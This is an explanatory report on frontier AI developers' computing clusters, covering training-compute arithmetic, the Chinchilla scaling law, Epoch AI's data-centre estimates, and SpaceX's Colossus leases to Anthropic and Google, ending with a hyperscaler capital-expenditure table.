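# Competition between frontier AI developers and the building of very large computing clusters

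## What a training cluster is and why developers want larger ones

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit huge quantities of text and other data, and every answer the finished model gives requires more computation. They therefore buy or rent hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and put them in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city.

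According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital expenditure on AI (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of the build-out from satellite images, permits and company statements.

People who call this spending a race assume that more computing power, or "compute", improves a developer's models or lets it release them sooner. People who want governments to steer AI through the supply of chips assume much the same. Part of this assumption can be checked with simple arithmetic. The rest depends on how developers use their chips, and they publish very little about that.

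### From one chip to a site

An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A cluster is a large number of these chips networked to work on one job.

The chips sit in servers next to ordinary processors and memory, and the servers sit in racks. One standard Nvidia rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in other kinds of data centre commonly use about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers.

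Training also puts heavy demands on the network between the racks. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes the usual method, synchronous training. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. It then calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). All the groups average their gradients, make the same update, and only then move on to the next slice.

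The chips in a training run work in step, so one chip that is 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. In 2024 a single failure among 100,000 GPUs could force all of them to restart from the last saved copy of the model. In one run at ByteDance, chips slowed down one after another, and the run fell from 40% of the hardware's peak performance to 30% before engineers found the slow chips, removed them and restarted. Distance also adds delay, because a signal in optical fibre takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, not counting delays in the equipment along the way. Developers therefore prefer to put the chips for one run in one place.

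Published figures for a training cluster's power are easy to misread. Epoch AI separates nested levels of consumption: the GPUs alone, the servers that contain them, all the computing equipment including the switches between servers, and the whole facility including cooling and lighting. IT power, the level just below the whole facility, is the electrical power that a site's computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling.

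Nvidia's H100, the GPU that the industry uses as a yardstick, draws at most 700 watts. In its energy estimate for xAI's model Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies that figure by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. On those assumptions, 100,000 H100s need about 142 megawatts of IT power, and the whole site needs about 170. If a company announces "a gigawatt" without saying whether it means IT power or site power, the figure is uncertain by roughly a fifth or more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

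### The arithmetic of a training run

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a decimal part. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. A chip's speed is a rate, FLOP per second. The two connect simply:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance that the training run uses. The ByteDance figures of 30 to 40% are a fair guide.

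The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it stores each number in 16 bits. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would deliver 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and take about 165 days to complete that run. A million H100s at the same utilisation would take about 17 days.

The answer depends on how coarsely the chips store their numbers, because they calculate faster with fewer bits. This affects the commonest unit in the field too. An H100 equivalent is computing capacity expressed as the number of H100s with the same peak performance, and Epoch AI defines that peak at 8 bits: 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. (Nvidia's data sheet gives double that, for a special case that seldom applies.) Its reason is that most frontier training runs, to the best of its knowledge, now use 8-bit numbers.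 The choice halves the time:

| H100s | 16-bit peak, 35% utilisation | 8-bit peak, 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 days | 84 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 days | 8 days |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is 102 days, which falls between the figures in the two columns. The estimate also implies that each chip performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 56% of the 16-bit peak or 29% of the 8-bit peak. This check is weaker than it looks because both the hours and the FLOP rest largely on xAI's public statements, which the researchers call "often vague".

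The estimate in the bottom row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that a million chips work as efficiently as a hundred thousand. The waiting and failures that Patel and colleagues describe get worse as clusters grow. If utilisation fell to 25%, training would take 23 days instead of 17, which is still a large advantage over a rival who needs five months.

A developer with ten times the chips can train the same model in a tenth of the time and release it first, or train for the same 165 days and put ten times as much computation into the model.

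### What ten times the computation buys

For several years developers had a formula for the second option. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The field calls the result the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test it. They fitted the error of a model to

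L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E, estimated at 1.69, is the error that no model can remove, because text is not wholly predictable. The other two terms are the reducible error. One shrinks as the model grows, with a fitted exponent of α = 0.34, and the other shrinks as the data grow, with a fitted exponent of β = 0.28.

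Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides its computation between model size and data in the best proportion, the reducible error falls with total computation raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.154. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70), and another tenfold increase cuts what remains by about 30%. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the computation.

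In absolute terms, the improvements are small. A run the size of Chinchilla's, around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, leaves a reducible error of about 0.24 on top of the fixed 1.69, and ten times the computation would reduce the 0.24 to 0.17. The law appealed to developers because the improvement was steady, so they could fit the curve on small, cheap models and roughly predict how well a very expensive one would perform before paying for it. But the law covers only the error in predicting text. Whether the lower error justifies a bill ten times as large depends on what the better model can do and how many customers switch to it, neither of which the law predicts.

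Companies have kept paying for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months.

Pre-training, the phase that the Chinchilla law describes, teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Until 2024, most large language models got about 100 times more computation in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, developers introduced a new kind of post-training that relies on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems, often in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting "reasoning models" work through intermediate steps before they reply.

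Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough estimate of the difference in dollars. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, the new techniques would let it reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The researchers warn that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. Even so, a saving of about that size is worth as much as the entire tenfold increase in cluster size shown in the last section's table.

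The better evidence suggests that pre-training still worked, although many people took this to mean that it had stopped. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted benchmark scores to pre-training computation across the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, a period that left little time for methods to improve. He then extrapolated the trend to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored on or above it. On his account, more pre-training still improved models at the expected rate, and developers shifted away from it because they had found a cheaper way to improve them.

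Epoch AI reports one estimate that the compute used for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Tripling post-training from there would double total training compute, and tripling it again would multiply the new total by two and a half. Epoch's researchers concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not continue for much more than a year.

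Reasoning has also increased demand for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, because a model that works through intermediate steps does more arithmetic for each reply. Some of the same computation is also needed during training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce its attempts before they can be graded.

### Why GPT-5 took a smaller run than GPT-4.5

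The size of a developer's clusters does not reliably predict the size of its next model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the training computation of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

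No one outside OpenAI can state the size of the GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 training run to within a factor of two. Estimates for GPT-4.5 alone vary widely. Epoch AI's list of large models gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked as low precision. The same list gives GPT-4 2.1 × 10²⁵, so if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, as tmychow assumes, its figure should be over three times higher. In their article on GPT-5, the researchers expect GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would imply a still higher figure. They still think it very likely that GPT-4.5 had a larger run than GPT-5.

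Their explanation starts with the better return on an extra dollar spent on post-training than on pre-training. That doesn't explain why OpenAI did not apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of trial and error, each trial costs more on a bigger model, and good training problems take months to collect. OpenAI could not wait that long because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. If he is right, competition led OpenAI to choose a smaller training run. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep inference cheap, but the researchers are unsure how much this mattered, because it could have trained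 a large model and distilled it into a small one.

OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in the year that its flagship model's training run got smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimate is based mainly on OpenAI's own disclosure that it went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts.

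About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference for roughly a billion users, and about half went to research and development. A model's final training run uses a modest share of the research and development computing. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or final training runs. It also estimated from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A final run as expensive as Grok 4's would have cost about 5% of the 2025 figure.

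Developers use the same chips to train their largest models, to run experiments on how to train them, and to serve paying customers. A developer short of chips has to cut back on one of these. These competing uses seem to explain the demand for computing capacity better than the size of any single model does. More chips let a laboratory test more ideas, serve more people and still keep a large block free for months of training. Better methods do not obviously reduce the demand. They improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same capability takes less computation, but developers need chips to run the experiments that produce them.

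In September 2025, Epoch's researchers expected training runs to start growing again. They wrote that the model after GPT-5 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply reinforcement learning at that scale. A shortage of good pre-training data or of well-built reinforcement learning problems might prevent this, they wrote. They also noted that when a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the computation used to train the large model should count toward the small one's total.

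### The largest sites

Computing sites are easier to count than training runs because they are visible from above. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a timeline of which AI data centre was the largest by operational computing capacity. The first major entry is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis in 122 days and which had a capacity of 100,000 H100 equivalents on 2 September 2024. By 28 May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, at 760,000. The lead changed hands repeatedly, with Microsoft, Amazon and Meta setting five new records between them in the eight months from October 2025.

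The researchers give a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The increase by a factor of 7.6 over the 633 days between the first and last dates also works out to a doubling every 7.1 months. The researchers fitted their rate to about ten data points, each an estimate. To simulate the errors in those estimates, they randomly varied the data a thousand times and got rates mostly between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

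*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds a slower pace over a longer period, with the performance of the leading systems doubling every nine months from 2019 to 2025. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster than power, doubling every seven months, because chips perform about 40% more computation per watt each year.

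AI data centres can rank differently by power than by computing capacity, because chips differ so much in efficiency. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts of operational IT power. Amazon owns the Indiana campus and Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, followed with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. A report that Epoch AI published the same day called Colossus 2 the world's largest by computing capacity.

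Both statements were consistent with its data. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computation for each watt than the newer Nvidia chips in rival sites. A later edition of the database, whose latest listed update is of 23 November 2026, has Colossus 2 in front on both measures. Epoch AI gives the power and the computing capacity, both operational, from which the last column follows by division:

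| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

At the same 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt, Colossus 2's 946 megawatts in early November would have supported about 1.1 million, well above New Carlisle's 818,000.

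Figures like 1,037 are estimates, and their reliability varies. For most sites, the researchers start with cooling. They count the chillers or cooling towers in a satellite image, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and therefore how much IT power it can support. They infer which chips are inside from the owner's known purchases, and use the chips to estimate computing capacity. The cooling method worked very well for a Google building in Omaha, where seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. It failed at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

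Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so its 91-megawatt lead over Colossus 2 was well within the margin of error. The researchers claim accuracy within a factor of 1.3 for the computing capacity of record-holding sites, and within three months for the date. The figure for Colossus 2 is more reliable than most because its owner is one of the few to have disclosed the type and number of chips at a site.

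A large site is not necessarily a large training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are within about ten kilometres of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not they are networked together. Even a fully networked campus may serve several customers and run many jobs at once.

A training run can also spread over more than one cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough computing power, according to the web notes *GPT 4.5*. Developers may need to do this again. Epoch AI's explainer on AI data centres estimated that if runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would need about 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years. It expected a single site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to offer twice that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier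 Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Fairwater would be completed in September 2027, but by November 2026 the forecast had moved to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's researchers had also written in June that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. A developer that wants a run of 2.5 million H100 equivalents before a large enough site is ready will have to join sites together or train for longer on a smaller cluster.

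## xAI's Colossus: built in 122 days, then rented to competitors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ten months later it was running Colossus, the Memphis cluster that opens Epoch AI's timeline of record-holding sites. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, went public in November. Companies that sell shares have to disclose a good deal about their spending and their customers, so outsiders know more about Colossus than about most sites of its size. They know, for instance, that SpaceX has let the whole of the original Colossus to Anthropic.

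### Building fast

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for the share sale, xAI brought the first Colossus cluster online in 122 days by installing it in the shell of an existing factory. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. As calculated in the last section, 100,000 H100s need about 142 megawatts of IT power, so xAI built something larger in about a sixth of the time. The comparison slightly favours xAI because the benchmark includes constructing the building.

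xAI also started with its own power supply, from gas turbines it installed at the site. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says the turbines first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls, and that xAI got away with this by classing them as "temporary". He adds that credible reports link the site to a rise in hospital admissions related to poor air quality. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, notified xAI that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. Some of xAI's speed therefore came from running turbines before it had permits for them, which a rival could copy only by accepting the same legal risk.

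Within months xAI had doubled the cluster to around 200,000 GPUs, and by May 2026 it held more than 220,000, according to The Tech Portal. By then SpaceX also had Colossus 2, a larger site in the same area. Its first cluster took 91 days to build.

SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI totaled about $52.6 billion over the seven quarters from the start of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026. It was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. It then doubled to $15.8 billion in the second quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported, and reached $16.4 billion in the third.

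The buildings account for a small part of this spending. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, seen by the financial research firm PitchBook, SpaceX put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure it later deleted. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes this as roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark. Epoch AI's estimates support that comparison if SpaceX's figure covers everything except servers and networking, since they put those remaining costs at about $12 million per megawatt for a typical site. Morningstar also suggests that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month, but this makes sense only if one ignores the chips. The 2025 spending alone equals ten months of the rent that Anthropic agreed to in May 2026.

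### What SpaceX means by a gigawatt

SpaceX told investors in June 2026 that Colossus and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power. It also called itself the first company to deploy a "coherent" gigawatt-scale training cluster, meaning one whose chips can all work on the same job.

These statements are hard to reconcile. Colossus 1 accounted for more than 300 megawatts, so Colossus 2 had at most about 700. SpaceX had a gigawatt-scale cluster only if it could run the two sites as one machine, and Bloomberg reported that same month that SpaceX's engineers had trouble doing so. SpaceX also said it believed it owned the largest AI training clusters on Earth, but by Epoch AI's estimates, the largest site a week earlier was Meta's Prometheus.

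The company's later figures are closer to satellite estimates. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September, according to Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. Five weeks later, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.25 gigawatts, roughly a quarter less than SpaceX claimed.

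Most of that gap has innocent explanations. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a set of marketing documents for the share sale, gives the company's capacity as "nameplate compute draw", the most power that the equipment is rated to use. If the 1.7 gigawatts also included cooling and power conversion, the usual allowance of a fifth would bring it down to about 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. The remaining difference is well within Epoch AI's margin of error. By late November, Epoch AI had also raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, for a total of about 1.55 gigawatts with Colossus 1. SpaceX's figures for total power look somewhat high and premature, but its June claim to a single gigawatt cluster is much more doubtful.

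### What the chips did for Grok

The cluster helped xAI catch up. Grok 4's training run is still the largest in Epoch AI's published findings. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Grok reached the frontier in scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, faster than other developers had reported. It bases this claim on GPQA Diamond, a set of questions that experts wrote and checked.

A single benchmark that xAI chose itself is weak evidence. A late entrant can also expect to catch up faster than its predecessors did, because it can buy better chips and learn from methods others have developed. Still, xAI went from no models to a competitive one in the time many companies take to build a data centre, and it could not have trained Grok 4 without a cluster of about this size.

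xAI did not get a lead. In October 2026, Akash Sriram of Reuters wrote in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far overshadowed Grok. This is a reporter's judgement of the company's market position and doesn't measure how far behind its models are. User numbers also suggest that Grok trailed. SpaceX claimed about 550 million monthly users in early 2026 for Grok and its social network X combined, but only about 117 million people used Grok. OpenAI had roughly a billion users in 2025.

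OpenAI had that many users even though, by Epoch AI's estimates, it used less computation to train GPT-5 than xAI used to train Grok 4. Part of OpenAI's advantage is that ChatGPT came first. But there is little sign that Grok 4 drew many users away from ChatGPT, as it should have if training computation decided which company won users.

Grok's revenue was small compared with the cost of chips. In the first quarter of 2026, before any of the large rental contracts began, SpaceX's AI division, which also includes X and its advertising, took in $818 million and spent more than nine times that on infrastructure.

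### The lease in both companies' filings

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, but did not give a price. Two weeks later SpaceX published its prospectus, and Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would also take capacity in Colossus 2. It would use GB200s there, which are Nvidia chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

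By 3 June SpaceX had disclosed the terms. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX delivered the capacity. After an initial three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

A month has about 730 hours, so the price works out as

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.30 per GPU-hour

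For comparison, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost works out to about $2 per H100-hour. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Anthropic's payment also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking, and some of its GPUs are GB200s, which are faster than H100s. But the difference is large enough to suggest that renting out these chips is profitable, at least while chips are scarce.

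Anthropic disclosed its side of the arrangement in a registration statement on 26 October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the deal had grown a great deal over the summer. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The table sets these terms beside those of June, and beside a contract that SpaceX signed with Google:

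| | Anthropic, as of June 2026 | Anthropic, as of October 2026 | Google, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Total if the contract runs to the end | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | during 2029 | June 2029 |
| When either side may first give 90 days' notice | after three months | January and March 2027 (two agreements) | after 31 December 2026 |

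Either company can end the contract before 2029, so Anthropic is committed to paying far less than the headline totals. Under the June terms, it could have given notice after three months and left 90 days later, having paid at most six months' rent, or $7.5 billion. Under the October terms, it can give notice on one agreement once a fixed period ends in January 2027, and on the other in March. Even if the agreement with the later date covered the whole $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe at most seven months' rent from December, about $22 billion, which is less than a fifth of the headline figure.

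Musk wrote in late May that the lease was for 180 days and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to The Tech Portal, his reason was that SpaceX might need the chips back if its own demand rose sharply. On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. It wrote that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use the chips for its own models.

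By the third quarter the claim of independence looked weaker. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" had supplied 34.5% of its revenue, up from 19.5% a quarter earlier. On 29 October Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that this customer was Anthropic. The payments are consistent with that report. Customer B paid about $5 billion in the quarter, or $1.68 billion a month, which falls between the original rate and the amended one, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering chips. If Customer B is Anthropic, one competitor supplied about two-thirds of the AI division's revenue.

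Anthropic depends on SpaceX too. When the first deal was announced, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Under the filed terms, SpaceX can also cancel without giving any such reason once the fixed periods end. The lease is part of Anthropic's commitments of about $900.9 billion, a total that IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* takes from the company's amended filing of 10 November.

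### Google and the other tenants

SpaceX disclosed in a filing on 5 June that Google, itself one of the world's largest sellers of cloud computing, would pay it $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026. Google told the news agency AFP that this was "bridge capacity" to meet higher-than-expected demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google*.

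If SpaceX did not deliver the GPUs by 30 September, Google's contract allowed it to leave after a one-month grace period or take fewer chips for a lower fee, according to News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*. Three weeks after that deadline, Sriram listed Google and the AI company Reflection AI among SpaceX's paying customers.

Google's price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in May. The most likely reason is that Google gets newer chips, while much of Anthropic's original capacity is older chips in Colossus 1. But SpaceX may also have found that it could charge more.

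The two prices allow a rough estimate of how much computing capacity SpaceX has kept for itself. If Anthropic still pays the original price for its first 325,000 GPUs, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 480,000 more at that price, or about 220,000 at Google's price. Adding Google's own 110,000 brings the total rented to competitors to between 650,000 and 920,000 GPUs. Even at an H100's power consumption, which is low for a newer chip, these would need 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts in September and has built more since.

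If the assumptions are roughly right, SpaceX's competitors will soon be using more than half of its computing capacity. The assumptions could be wrong, since Anthropic may have agreed to a higher price for its original chips when it renegotiated. But SpaceX is keeping most of the capacity for Grok only if it raised its prices steeply.

### Why SpaceX rents to its competitors

The simplest explanation is that SpaceX had chips to spare. "xAI's Colossus 1 ended up with capacity that Grok's user base never grew into," Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook says in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic had too little capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annualized rate in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. Axios also points out that the lease let SpaceX avoid writing off billions of dollars'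 worth of unused chips just before it sold shares.

SpaceX more or less admitted this at first, describing the deal in its 20 May prospectus as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Two weeks later, it had dropped the word "unused" and wrote of monetising "a portion of" its capacity. SpaceX was about to sell shares, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the second wording.

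Axios repeats a figure from the news site The Information that the company was using only 11% of the potential of its chips. Axios notes that it is unclear how much of this reflects low demand and how much reflects chips that worked inefficiently. If "potential" means theoretical peak performance, even a well-run training job reaches only 30 to 40%, so 11% would mean that the chips did about a third of the work they could reasonably have done. That is poor, but it would not mean that 89% of the chips were idle.

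Spare capacity explains the first lease well and the later ones badly. A company with too many chips would be expected to stop buying them, and SpaceX bought more:

| Period | AI capital expenditure | AI revenue | Computing capacity at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion | about 1.0 GW |
| Second quarter | $15.8 billion | $2.6 billion | 1.4 GW |
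| Third quarter | $16.4 billion | $7.6 billion | 1.7 GW |

Some of the second quarter's spending was probably for orders that SpaceX placed before it had any tenants. That explanation is weaker for the third quarter, and Sriram reports that SpaceX expects to keep spending at about the same rate.

If xAI rented out Colossus in May because it had spare capacity, then Musk did buy the chips to win the model race, but Grok didn't attract enough users to need them all. A huge cluster would then be good evidence of its builder's hopes when it ordered the chips, but not of how the builder is doing now.

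Bloomberg's report of 12 June suggests that the trouble was technical. SpaceX had network delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, according to the account of the report in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 1 had an ageing network and a mix of chip generations, whereas the newer campuses use only Blackwell chips.

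Both problems matter in synchronous training, where a Blackwell chip that shares a run with an H100 spends much of its time waiting for the slower chip. The old network equipment and the mixture of chips seem more likely causes than the distance between sites. Over ten miles of optical fibre, a round trip should add less than a fifth of a millisecond, which is long for a network inside one building but far shorter than the delay between sites in different states.

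Such problems affect inference much less, because a small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the site. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve and said it would use the capacity mainly for inference, so the building could be worth more to Anthropic than to a developer that wanted to add it to a giant training run.

Constantin goes further and writes that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it could not make the site work for its own models, but this claim is too strong. The network trouble came before the lease but may not have caused it, and Musk gave a milder explanation, that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2. SpaceX could also have used Colossus 1 to serve Grok's users, if there had been enough of them. And network trouble at Colossus 1 cannot explain why SpaceX let Anthropic into Colossus 2.

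The technical explanation does show that adding up a company's chips can overstate the size of the model it could train. SpaceX owned several hundred thousand GPUs around Memphis but apparently could not use them all in one training run. A rival, government or anyone else trying to predict a developer's next model from its total capacity also needs to know how its sites are connected.

By the autumn, SpaceX appeared to have gone into the business of renting out computing power. On 20 May, Musk announced that it was offering "AI compute as a service at significant scale" and was talking to other companies, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. SpaceX's marketing documents listed selling computing power and selling "intelligence" as ways to make money from AI. The contracts with Google and Reflection AI followed, then the much larger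 one with Anthropic. Sriram describes the resulting business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's.

It is much less clear that Musk planned this from the start. SpaceX built Colossus to train Grok, and announced a rental business two weeks after it had its first tenant. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to describe a lucky escape from excess capacity as a strategy. SpaceX's actions since then are better evidence of a strategy than its description. It has kept building while tenants use much of its existing capacity, and it accepted longer fixed periods in the amended lease, although in May it had wanted a short one so that it could take the chips back.

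When a company rents out its computing clusters, their size is no longer a reliable sign of its ambitions for its own models. Part of Colossus 2 was serving Claude, so the site's growth through 2026 didn't necessarily mean that Grok was about to overtake Claude. Renting out Colossus also helped a rival compete, even if Musk had hoped its size would discourage rivals. Anthropic doubled usage limits for many paying customers of its programming tool as soon as it signed the first deal.

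SpaceX is still developing its own models. In June it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. In April it had taken an option to buy Cursor, which makes a programming tool, for $60 billion in shares, partly to train Grok on data about how programmers work. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion if it had declined the purchase, but it has since signed a merger agreement.

From January 2027, SpaceX can give Anthropic notice and take back part of the capacity it rents to Anthropic within 90 days. If Grok needs those chips and SpaceX still leaves them with Anthropic, that will show that SpaceX is prioritizing rental income over its own model.

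## Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon: building from their own profits

Like SpaceX, the four largest builders divide their chips between their own models and paying customers, but they spend far more. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, about three times their 2024 total.

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, latest guidance | 2027, from third-quarter results |
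|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | about 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | to "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 | to accelerate from January to June |
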